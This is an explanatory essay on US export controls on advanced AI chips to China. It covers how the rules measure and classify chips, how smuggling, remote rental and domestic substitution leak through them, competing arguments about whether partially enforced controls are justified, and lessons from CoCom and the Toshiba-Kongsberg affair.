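# Compute export controls under partial enforcement: effectiveness and legitimacy

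## How the chip controls work

An export control is a rule that forbids sending an item to certain places or buyers, or for certain uses, without government permission. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, with China as the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The chip rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which also cover lasers, machine tools and aerospace equipment.

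The controls have never been a complete barrier. Chinese companies have obtained restricted chips through smugglers, rented computing power abroad and bought some chips with the US government's permission. BIS also left one major rule unenforced. This raises the question of whether a restriction must prevent access to be justified and to last.

### Why chips are a point of control

Developers train and run large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. Very few companies can supply them. The American firms Nvidia and AMD design most of the AI chips on general sale. According to ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from a law-and-economics research center, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet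 lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns.

A government with influence over those few firms can slow the flow of chips to a country, but it has much less control over ideas. The EAR do not cover technology and software that are publicly available without restriction, so a published paper can cross a border without a license, but running a model still requires chips. The short supply chain also has a drawback for Washington, because TSMC and ASML are foreign companies and the controls work much better when their home governments cooperate.

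BIS has usually described the purpose of the controls in military terms. It announced that the 2022 and 2023 rules restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the feared uses. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) also records broader aims: keeping the American lead in chips and AI, slowing the growth of a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry, and countering "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting commercial technology to military use. When it announced the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) added a commitment to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology.

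These aims can conflict. A chip sold to a Chinese company adds to China's computing power, but it also brings revenue to an American firm and may keep the buyer dependent on American hardware. The Congressional Research Service found people arguing for tighter controls because of the added computing power and for looser ones because of the revenue and dependence.

### Measuring computing power

The rules sort AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of each operation. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip that became the industry's common yardstick, can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore

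1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

or about 15,800. The multiplication by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. At 16 bits the H100 performs about half as many operations per second, each one counts double, and the result is the same.

A data-center chip falls in the most restricted class if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more, and the H100 has more than three times that. The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. Without it, a buyer could get around the limit by combining many small chips that each stayed below 4,800.

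Estimates of smuggling or of national computing capacity usually combine different chip models, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. If the conversion is based on TPP, analysts divide a chip's TPP by the H100's. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the company made for China, performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. This gives it a TPP of about 2,370, or 0.15 H100e, so a thousand H20s equal about 150 H100e. By the same method, the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100e. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a figure of about 750 from the technology site TechCrunch.

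Totals in H100e are rough because the unit is based on TPP, which measures how fast a chip does arithmetic but not how fast it fetches data from memory or exchanges data with other chips. The H20 has fast memory and suits inference, the running of a finished model, so its rating of 0.15 H100e understates its value for that work.

### One chip from sale to delivery

Suppose a reseller wants to supply a server with eight H100s to a data center in Spain owned by the Spanish subsidiary of a company in Beijing. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, another firm built the server there, and nothing in the shipment will ever enter the United States.

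American law also applies to many chips made abroad, because of the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, the United States claims control over certain foreign-made goods if American technology or software went into making them, or if they came from a factory that relies on equipment derived from American technology. One essential machine can be enough, and BIS's published version of the rule counts testing equipment as essential. Almost every advanced chip factory needs such machines. In 2020 BIS expanded the rule to cut off foreign-made chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The version for AI chips covers goods bound for any country, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that BIS kept that worldwide scope when it revised the controls in November 2026.

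The foreign direct product rule only brings the server under the EAR. Whether the reseller needs a license (BIS's permission for that particular export) depends on other facts about the sale.

The first of these is the item's classification, which is its code on a Commerce Department list of controlled items. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The H100 server is clearly a controlled item.

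The license requirement also depends on the destination. Before November 2026, the rules required a license to send such hardware to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and BIS has since added five more. The list includes China but not Spain, so if destination were the only test, the reseller could ship the server to Spain without waiting for a license.

A seller needs a license if the buyer or the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in a country in the EAR's Country Group D:5, regardless of where the data center is. Group D:5 consists of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The reseller in the example needs a license because of the parent in Beijing. The headquarters test took effect on November 17, 2023, and BIS restated it in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License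 Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) after exporters asked whether the agency was still enforcing it.

A buyer may also be on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organizations to which nobody may send controlled items without a license. BIS adds organizations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Because the list identifies organizations by name, a restructured company can fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service cites Honor, a business that Huawei sold to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. Huawei reportedly moved some research teams and technology to Honor, which BIS did not list and which resumed working with American suppliers. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to cover any company at least half owned by listed organizations. It suspended this rule for a year that November (BIS, 2025).

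License requirements also depend on end use. For example, an item that a seller could otherwise export without a license needs one if it will help to build or run a supercomputer in China.

Several of these tests depend on what the seller knew, and the EAR define knowledge broadly, to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. BIS may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts, so a reseller who avoids asking who owns the Spanish data center gains little protection from not knowing. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), an article on a New York University site, describes how BIS used the high-probability standard in July 2025 against an exporter of chip-design software to China, as part of a $140 million resolution with BIS and the Justice Department. The November 2026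 rule is stricter. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data center refuses to give information about its customers, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. But an honest seller whom a customer deceives with good forged papers has not broken a rule that depends on knowledge, even though the chips have still been diverted.

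If the reseller applies for a license, BIS judges the application under a stated review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS denies the application unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve it. Under "case-by-case review", BIS weighs each application without a presumption either way. The policy can matter more than the license requirement itself. For years BIS applied a presumption of denial to high-performance AI chips for China, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) recounts, and this was nearly a ban. Some transactions qualify for a license exception, a standing permission that lets the seller proceed without applying.

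The law still applies after delivery. If the Spanish data center later ships the server to Shanghai, or passes it to another company inside Spain, that transfer may need its own license. Sending a lawfully sold chip on to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it is called diversion. Remote access is harder to regulate. A company in China can rent the computing power of chips in another country without owning or importing them. BIS had advised for years that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

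### The rules from 2022 to 2025

BIS released the first chip rules on October 7, 2022. They covered chips that had both high computing performance and fast connections to other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. It reduced their connection speed, in the A800's case from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, but left their computing performance largely unchanged. These sales were legal, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for the language model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

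In October 2023 BIS closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped connection speed as a condition and relied on TPP and performance density. This change brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. The rule also introduced the headquarters test. In a companion rule, BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, have since needed a license to supply the listed entities. Nvidia redesigned its chips again, and the H20 was the main result.

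The H20 stayed on sale in China until April 2025, when BIS told Nvidia it would need a license to sell the chip there. BIS notified the company directly, without first publishing a general rule. In July the administration reversed itself and said it would grant the licenses. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and of AMD's comparable MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Chinese authorities then raised their own security concerns about the H20.

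The remaining three changes came in 2025 and 2026. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) opened the way to licensed sales of Nvidia's stronger H200. The November 2026 rule addresses remote access.

### Effectiveness, durability and legitimacy

People who call the controls a success or a failure often have different things in mind, and it helps to keep three standards apart.

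Effectiveness is how much a control reduces the computing power its targets obtain, compared with having no control. A control can therefore be effective even if some restricted chips get through. It can also be weak when everyone obeys it, and Nvidia, for example, broke no rule by selling the H800.

A control is durable if it keeps its effect and its political, allied and legal support over years. The license requirement for the H20 was not very durable, because the government that imposed it relented within about three months.

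A control is legitimate if it is lawfully made, treats like cases alike, and can be justified to those it burdens. These include American companies that lose sales and foreign buyers that lose access, most of which have done nothing wrong. A control could sharply cut China's computing power and still be illegitimate if BIS had no authority to issue it or enforced it only against companies out of favor.

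Legitimacy includes legal standing, which can mean either the authority behind a rule or a person's right to challenge it in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule appears to stretch BIS's authority under ECRA, and that BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a law on remote access. A rule with doubtful authority may stay in force for years because nobody with the right to challenge it has a reason to sue.

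## Does a restriction have to be fully enforced to be justified?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought restricted AI chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. People who accept figures like this disagree about what they mean for the controls. Some conclude that the government must enforce the controls thoroughly or give them up. Others think the controls are worth having for whatever access they remove. Officials who want room to bargain treat them as something to relax or trade when interests change, and many critics believe that denying China chips mostly builds up its own chipmakers.

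### Enforcing a control thoroughly or dropping it

The thorough-enforcement view runs as follows:

1. An export control imposes costs on people who have done nothing wrong, mainly sellers who lose business and buyers who lose access.
2. Only the security that the control provides can justify those costs.
3. The control provides that security only if its targets cannot get the chips.
4. When enforcement leaks, the targets get the chips anyway, and the profit goes to sellers who break the rule.
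5. A government should therefore enforce the control thoroughly or drop it.

People in Washington who argue this way usually want better enforcement. Scissors and Wong write in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that the government cannot claim to want to win the AI race while knowingly protecting loopholes for China. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, gave similar testimony, asking a House panel to "close the loopholes", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026).

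Export controls have economic costs. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) cite Federal Reserve research finding that chip controls cut the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion (*Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*).

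The law professors Bloomfield and Gordon make the argument in economic terms. They call the current controls the worst of both worlds, because technology leaks to China while American firms lose some of their incentive to invest. They argue that a control works like a tax on the companies that produce the American lead. A company's research spending depends largely on the size of its market, and in 2022 Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm.

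They trace the leaks to the same cost. During the Cold War the government could keep broad controls in place because it paid for so much of the industry's work. It supplied 65% of American research and development money in 1960, and NASA and the Defense Department were the only buyers of semiconductors for the first four years of production. By 2024 the federal share had fallen to 19%, and businesses supplied 75%. Companies that earn little from the government and a lot from China press for looser rules, and the government loosens them. Chinese firms then use the lax periods to stockpile equipment and to access advanced chips through the cloud.

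Much of the leakage in this account was lawful, so more inspectors would not have stopped it. Bloomfield and Gordon propose combining stricter controls with tax credits for the industries that lose sales, which would give companies less reason to fight the rules and more money for research. One objection is that chip factories already run at full capacity, so other customers buy the chips China cannot. Bloomfield and Gordon accept this for the short run, but reply that companies plan long-term investment around the market they expect to have. Another objection is that tax credits would be a handout to some of the world's richest companies. They answer that the government can target the subsidy narrowly at research spending.

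Their evidence for leakage is stronger than their evidence for lost research. A fall in market value reflects what investors expected companies to lose, and the link between market size and research comes from general economic studies. Neither measures how much research the chip companies have given up.

The claim that cheats profit is well supported. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. But that premium is also a sign that the control has some effect, because at those prices a Chinese company's budget buys only half to two-thirds as many chips.

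The third step is the weak one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume a government can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries and block equivalent access through the cloud, but do not provide any of these abilities. This is a good reason to expect leaks, but it does not show that a control which stops half the chips provides no security.

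Thorough enforcement also increases the burdens in the first step. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's account of the November 2026 rule, warns of immediate disruption for Israel-based designers of advanced chips, because they cannot qualify for one of the rule's two kinds of approved status. Each time BIS closes a loophole, it is likely to restrict some companies that were never part of the problem.

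### Counting the access a control removes

People who take the marginal view reject the idea that security is all or nothing:

1. A control is justified if the security it adds is worth more than the control costs.
2. Every chip kept from a target adds some security, even if other chips get through.
3. After all the leaks, the chip controls still keep a large amount of computing power from their targets.
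4. The resulting gain in security outweighs the costs to companies, buyers and allies.
5. The controls are therefore justified even though they leak.

*How Banned AI Chips End up in China*, from the online publication The Substrate (May 2026), judges that smuggling is serious but does not make the controls ineffective. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise describes the goal as raising the barriers to entry rather than achieving a perfect embargo. Most people judge other laws this way, such as income tax, which raises money even though some people evade it.

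A simple measure helps to test the third step:

access removed = purchases that would have happened − (smuggled + rented + replacement computing power)

The first term covers chips that the target would have bought but the control forbids. Chips sold under a license do not count, because the control never removed them. The terms in brackets cover only what the target obtained because of the control. If a Chinese company would have rented 10,000 H100e abroad even without the control, that rental is not a leak. Replacement computing power includes chips from Chinese makers and suppliers in other countries.

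The November 2026 rule was an attempt to reduce the amount of compute that Chinese companies rent. According to Holland & Knight, sellers now need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent.

Smuggling figures are easy to misread because nobody can observe what China would have bought without the controls. If a third of China's computing power was smuggled, the controls might be very weak, or they might have blocked most lawful purchases, making the smuggled chips a large share of a small total. Telling these cases apart requires estimating both how much was smuggled and how much China would otherwise have bought.

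The measure also counts hardware rather than what people can do with it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve AI through more efficient algorithms and model designs, and that DeepSeek released a competitive model despite limited hardware. Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources, but the lost access may matter less than the chip count suggests.

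The fourth step is hard to settle because it compares unlike things. The costs are mostly in dollars, but the benefit is a reduction in a rival's computing power, and someone must judge how much that reduction is worth to security. Supporters and opponents of the controls can therefore disagree at this step even if they agree on every number in the formula.

### Keeping a lead or guarding a threshold

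How much security each blocked chip adds depends on what the control is for. One possible aim is for the United States to have much more computing power than China. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee that controls are important for preserving America's technological and economic position. Another aim is to keep anyone from getting enough computing power to build something catastrophic.

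An invented example shows how differently leakage affects the two aims. Suppose a target country has 500,000 H100e that no control can touch, and would buy another 1,000,000 if it could. Its rival has 6,600,000. Under the control, the target smuggles in 200,000 H100e, rents an extra 150,000 abroad and makes 250,000 in replacement chips. The access removed is

1,000,000 − (200,000 + 150,000 + 250,000) = 400,000 H100e.

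Suppose also that a dangerous project needs 800,000 H100e, and that the target's government can put everything it has into one project.

| Situation | Access removed (H100e) | Target's total (H100e) | Rival's lead | Can the target reach 800,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 1,500,000 | 4.4 to 1 | Yes |
| Control with all three leaks | 400,000 | 1,100,000 | 6.0 to 1 | Yes |
| Half the smuggling stopped | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 6.6 to 1 | Yes |
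| All the smuggling stopped | 600,000 | 900,000 | 7.3 to 1 | Yes |
| Smuggling and extra rental stopped | 750,000 | 750,000 | 8.8 to 1 | No |

If the aim is to maintain a lead, leakage reduces the control's benefit in proportion. Every 100,000 H100e that leaks restores a tenth of the access that a perfect control would remove, and every improvement in enforcement widens the lead. If the aim is to keep the target below the threshold, the control achieves nothing until the last row. Even if smuggling ended completely, the extra rental alone would be enough to take the target to the threshold.

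However, keeping developers below a compute threshold does not always require perfect enforcement. The control works as long as the leaks are too small to bring any one developer up to the threshold. If the dangerous project needed 1,200,000 H100e, the control would succeed with all three leaks still open.

Real thresholds may be low compared with the known leaks. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that a training run of 10^26 operations has become a standard trigger for extra government scrutiny. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, each chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so the run needs about 32,000 H100s. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling is about 20 times that number. If the danger began at 10^26 operations, the controls had already failed to keep a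 dangerous amount of compute out of China by the end of 2025.

A leak of computing power that is too small to matter one year could matter a few years later, because better algorithms could reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) expect this to happen. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, they propose a worldwide "pause button" that would stop any training run above a set limit, and they want experts to revise that limit regularly as algorithms improve.

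CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory to match the leading American ones. It estimates that China could already assemble the 100,000 or so processors of the largest American training cluster of the time, despite having less than a third as many AI chips overall. But CSIS expects a single leading model to need millions of chips by 2030, which smugglers and makeshift clusters could not supply. The computing power needed for a particular dangerous ability tends to fall, while the amount needed to keep up with the leaders has been rising. The same controls can therefore become worse at preventing China from gaining that ability and better at preventing it from keeping up.

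Some threshold proposals have little to do with the rivalry between the United States and China. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, tracking each one and keeping them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. They expect the great powers to restrain each other mainly through the threat of sabotage, and they hope China will guard its own chips as the United States wanted Russia to guard its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. For this purpose, a shipment that reaches a large Chinese company matters less than a smaller one that reaches a terrorist group.

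Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect perfect enforcement either. They write that security features in a chip's built-in software would reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips. Partial enforcement can therefore make it less likely that any group gathers enough chips to cause harm. But if one group does cause harm, keeping chips from the others does not undo it.

Much of this disagreement comes from different views about the future of AI. In its December 2026 analysis *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group asks whether AI that builds its own successors without human help would give the first country to have it a decisive lead, or whether the effects would spread gradually. If the effects are gradual, a relative lead is a sensible aim and some leakage is tolerable. If the breakthrough is decisive, the controls become more like a threshold problem, because a leak that let China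 get there first could cancel years of advantage.

### Controls as something to trade

The discretion view comes from treating export controls as ordinary foreign policy:

1. A control is one of several ways to serve national interests.
2. Those interests change, and so does what another government will offer in return for access.
3. A government that relaxes a control for a good enough return has used it well.
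4. Waiving a control, or leaving it unenforced, can therefore be justified.

The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes the Trump administration's conditional chip sales to approved Chinese customers as an attempt to keep some leverage through controlled access. It also includes the critics' response that American companies might be funding the Chinese technology that will make them obsolete.

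A government's interests can change, but repeatedly relaxing a control in exchange for concessions may reduce the control's value. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that negotiating controls as part of trade deals risks their long-term credibility and effectiveness. Chatham House adds that supply-chain partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan plan their industries around Washington's position and struggle to follow it when it keeps changing. A foreign government that expects further relaxations also has less reason to offer concessions for the current one.

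Rhodium Group modeled how policy choices would affect the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms. Under what it calls a transactional approach, which lets Chinese firms rent American computing power through large American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls to 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030. With robust enforcement and no H200 licenses, the 2027 ratio is 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

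Rhodium Group concluded that Washington would have to stop smuggling and unregulated compute rental under either policy. This counts against using the discretion view to excuse weak enforcement. A government cannot get much in return for access that buyers already get from smugglers, so a control needs reasonable enforcement before it is worth trading. The discretion view also doesn't support a rule that goes unenforced through neglect, because the government has received nothing in return.

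### Whether denial builds the rival supplier

People who hold the substitution view accept that the controls deny access, and think that this is what makes them harmful:

1. When Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, they have a reason to buy Chinese ones.
2. The new customers help Chinese chipmakers to invest and improve.
3. In time, the chipmakers replace more computing power than the controls remove.
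4. Stricter enforcement therefore brings China's independence closer.

In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, Sun (2026) argues that tighter controls strengthen the incentives behind Chinese AI by deepening the dependence that drives them. In *Strategic Stalemates*, Liu and Lee (2026) also question whether controls are effective in the long term, because they often increase China's self-reliance and research.

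The best evidence comes from an older control, a 2007 BIS rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 of them after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

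The affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the earlier average. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. The Chinese companies that supplied these firms with controlled products more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies.

This strongly supports the first two steps, although BIS chose the 18 products to drop partly because they had less military use or because other countries sold them too, rather than at random. The researchers therefore checked their results with other comparison methods. The third step needs more evidence, because patents and research spending measure effort, and a company can apply for many patents without making a product as good as the one it lost. Imports of the controlled goods from the whole world also fell, by 55.4%, so foreign suppliers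 did not replace the lost supply.

Advanced chips may be harder to replace than the goods in the 2007 rule. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027. Yet it finds little evidence, past or present, that a performance gap created by export controls lasts long. Opinion in China is also mixed. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run Global Times, one analyst expects a halt in H200 shipments to speed up the move to Chinese chips, while another thinks the gap between the best American and Chinese models could persist for some time.

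Rhodium Group's estimates for 2030 show how much depends on the growth of Chinese production:

| Policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Robust enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

For any given rate of growth in Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the larger gap. But on the substitution view, the policy also affects that rate. The most favorable assumption for the critics is that strict enforcement causes fast growth and a transactional approach causes slow growth. The estimates then give a ratio of 5 to 1 in 2030 under either policy, so strict enforcement gains nothing by that year but doesn't leave the United States worse off. It could do so later if Chinese production kept growing faster.

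The substitution argument also complicates the measure of access removed, because smuggling and substitution are not independent. Huawei loses a customer when a company buys smuggled Nvidia chips instead. If BIS stopped the smuggling, some of those buyers would turn to Chinese chips, and the access removed would rise by less than the number of chips seized. The invented example's figures for stopping the smuggling are upper limits, because they leave out any switch to Chinese chips.

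### Partial and selective enforcement

Even if a control passes these tests, officials can apply it unfairly. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight requirements for a system of rules to count as law, including that the rules be public, clear and possible to obey. The last requirement is congruence, which means that officials must act in line with the rules they have declared. Otherwise, people cannot tell from the published rules how the government will treat them.

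Imperfect enforcement alone does not breach this requirement. Suppose BIS catches only one smuggler in four because it has too few inspectors. The other three escape, but BIS has applied only the published rule and would have pursued them if it had known about them. Fuller regarded most of his requirements as ideals that legal systems meet to varying degrees.

Congruence fails when officials follow a different rule from the one they published. Suppose two resellers each divert 500 servers, and BIS has evidence against both but pursues only the one whose owner has no friends in government. In practice, BIS is enforcing a rule that forbids diversion only by people without connections, and companies could not learn that rule by reading the regulations.

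Partial enforcement is selective when an agency chooses whom to pursue on grounds other than the seriousness of the breach. Some of these grounds are defensible, such as having better evidence in one case or being able to finish it before a legal deadline. Under the test in *Rule of Law*, an account published by Cambridge, officials breach the requirement of generality when they use their discretion to draw distinctions that they could not justify, by public reasons, to everyone concerned. BIS could justify pursuing one reseller rather than another because the evidence against it was stronger, but not because the other had influential contacts. How a court would treat such a choice is a separate legal question.

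The two kinds of enforcement also give honest sellers different grounds for complaint. An honest seller who loses business to an undetected smuggler has a complaint mainly against the smuggler. If the government knew about the smuggler and looked away as a favor, the seller also has a complaint against the government. An agency that deliberately stays understaffed, or avoids asking questions, so that it won't have to act falls between these cases. Officials who do this for years have in effect adopted a different rule, even if they never single out a company to protect.

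A government's leniency can also create obligations. In a passage from the 1969 edition of his book, quoted in a post on the economics blog Café Hayek (DBx 2021), Fuller asks governments to respect "the justified expectations created by" their treatment of matters that no announced rule covers. In the case of remote access, companies built data centers relying on BIS's earlier advice that the EAR did not cover rentals. Punishing them for past rentals would have been unfair, but under Fuller's principle BIS could still change the rule for the future, as it did in November 2026.

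Licensing raises a related problem, because if BIS says it will review applications case by case, it follows its rule whether it approves or refuses them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* describes an ideal in which rules are clear enough that people are not at the mercy of official discretion. If applicants cannot tell what earns a license, the rule may give them almost no guidance. This objection applies most strongly to the discretion view, because a government that wants to bargain over its controls benefits from keeping its terms open.

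### Questions for each case

The arguments above suggest the following questions about any particular control:

1. Was the aim to keep a lead over a rival or to keep someone below a threshold, and who was the target?
2. How much access did the control remove after smuggling, rental and replacement, compared with what would have happened without it?
3. Did the leaks come from lawbreaking, from lawful gaps in the rule, or from the government's own decisions?
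4. Did companies, allies and lawmakers keep supporting the control once its costs became clear?
5. Did officials act on the rule they had published, and could they have defended their choices openly to the companies they pursued and to the competitors of those they spared?

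## Two earlier regimes: CoCom and the American satellite rules

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom had many members but almost no means of enforcement. In 1998 the US Congress put all commercial satellites under the rules for weapons exports, which the United States applied strictly and no other country copied. Comparing the two regimes helps show whether a control's effectiveness depends more on how strict it is or on how many suppliers apply it.

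### CoCom's lists and exceptions

Seven governments started CoCom in Paris in January 1950, and West Germany, Japan and six others had joined by 1953. It had no founding treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement to follow licensing rules that the members had adopted unanimously. CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods with possible military uses. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which grew and shrank with the political climate. By one count, the embargo covered 86 items in November 1949, 285 during the Korean War and 118 by July 1958.

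A CoCom member that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to ask for an exception. Representatives met every week to consider these requests, and any one member could block a sale. In 1977 they received 1,087 requests and rejected only 31. The United States objected to 30 of those 31, nearly all of which came from other countries' exporters, although American companies had filed about two-fifths of all requests. The United States was also the slowest to reply, and some foreign governments and businesses suspected it of holding up their sales to help American competitors.

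CoCom could not punish violators, and each member relied on its own customs officers and police to enforce the controls. The United States gradually lost its leverage over the other members. In a 1951 law, it threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, but it never did. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than the aid.

*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) gives an example of what this meant for an honest seller. In 1976 Cyril Bath, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because comparable presses were available from France, and asked CoCom for an exception. CoCom turned the request down because France had never admitted selling the presses. Cyril Bath lost the order, and the Soviet Union got French machines instead.

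### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

Around 1980 the Soviet Union learned from an American spy ring that the US Navy was tracking its submarines by their propeller noise, so it looked for machines that could cut quieter propellers. CoCom prohibited the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes, the directions in which the tool can move. But in 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba Corporation, agreed to sell the Soviets four nine-axis milling machines for about $17 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that guided them. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), each machine was two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes.

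The companies lied on the license applications for the machines, describing a two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad, and officials in both countries approved the sale. The companies did not use a third country to hide the destination. Norway had six people overseeing its export licenses at the time, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviets four five-axis machines disguised as drilling equipment. According to The Christian Science Monitor, lawyers hired by Toshiba Corporation found that the subsidiary's top management had authorized the sales.

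Accounts differ on how the affair became known. In one, an employee of the trading firm that arranged the deal wrote to CoCom after nobody would pay him to keep quiet. Pentagon officials said they had pieced it together from clues. The CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an intelligence officer's personal account, records that Japan rejected American evidence twice in 1986, the second time relying on information from Toshiba. Norway began a serious investigation in early 1987. Japan did not do so until the story reached the American press that April, and it admitted the violation by July.

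Japan then banned Toshiba Machine from trading with 14 Soviet-bloc countries for a year, a penalty that King's College London puts at more than $100 million. Police arrested two Toshiba Machine employees, and the chairman and president of Toshiba Corporation resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

Many members of Congress wanted to shut both groups out of the American market. The Reagan administration argued that sanctions would make allies less willing to cooperate, but Congress imposed them anyway in a 1988 trade law. *Executive Order 12661* (National Archives, 1988) barred federal purchases from Toshiba Machine, Kongsberg's trading company and their parent companies for three years, with some exceptions. It banned imports only from the two subsidiaries, so Toshiba Corporation could keep selling its own televisions and laptops to Americans.

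Both countries tightened their controls. Japan raised the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Nearly three years later, a paper published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that Japan's system was far more rigorous than ever before.

The punishment was less even-handed. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviets 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. The American sanctions named only the Toshiba and Kongsberg companies. Stronger evidence against those companies could justify the difference. Anti-Japanese feeling would be a much harder reason to defend in public, and the CIA officer recalled that some in Congress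 had used the case to stoke such feeling over the trade deficit.

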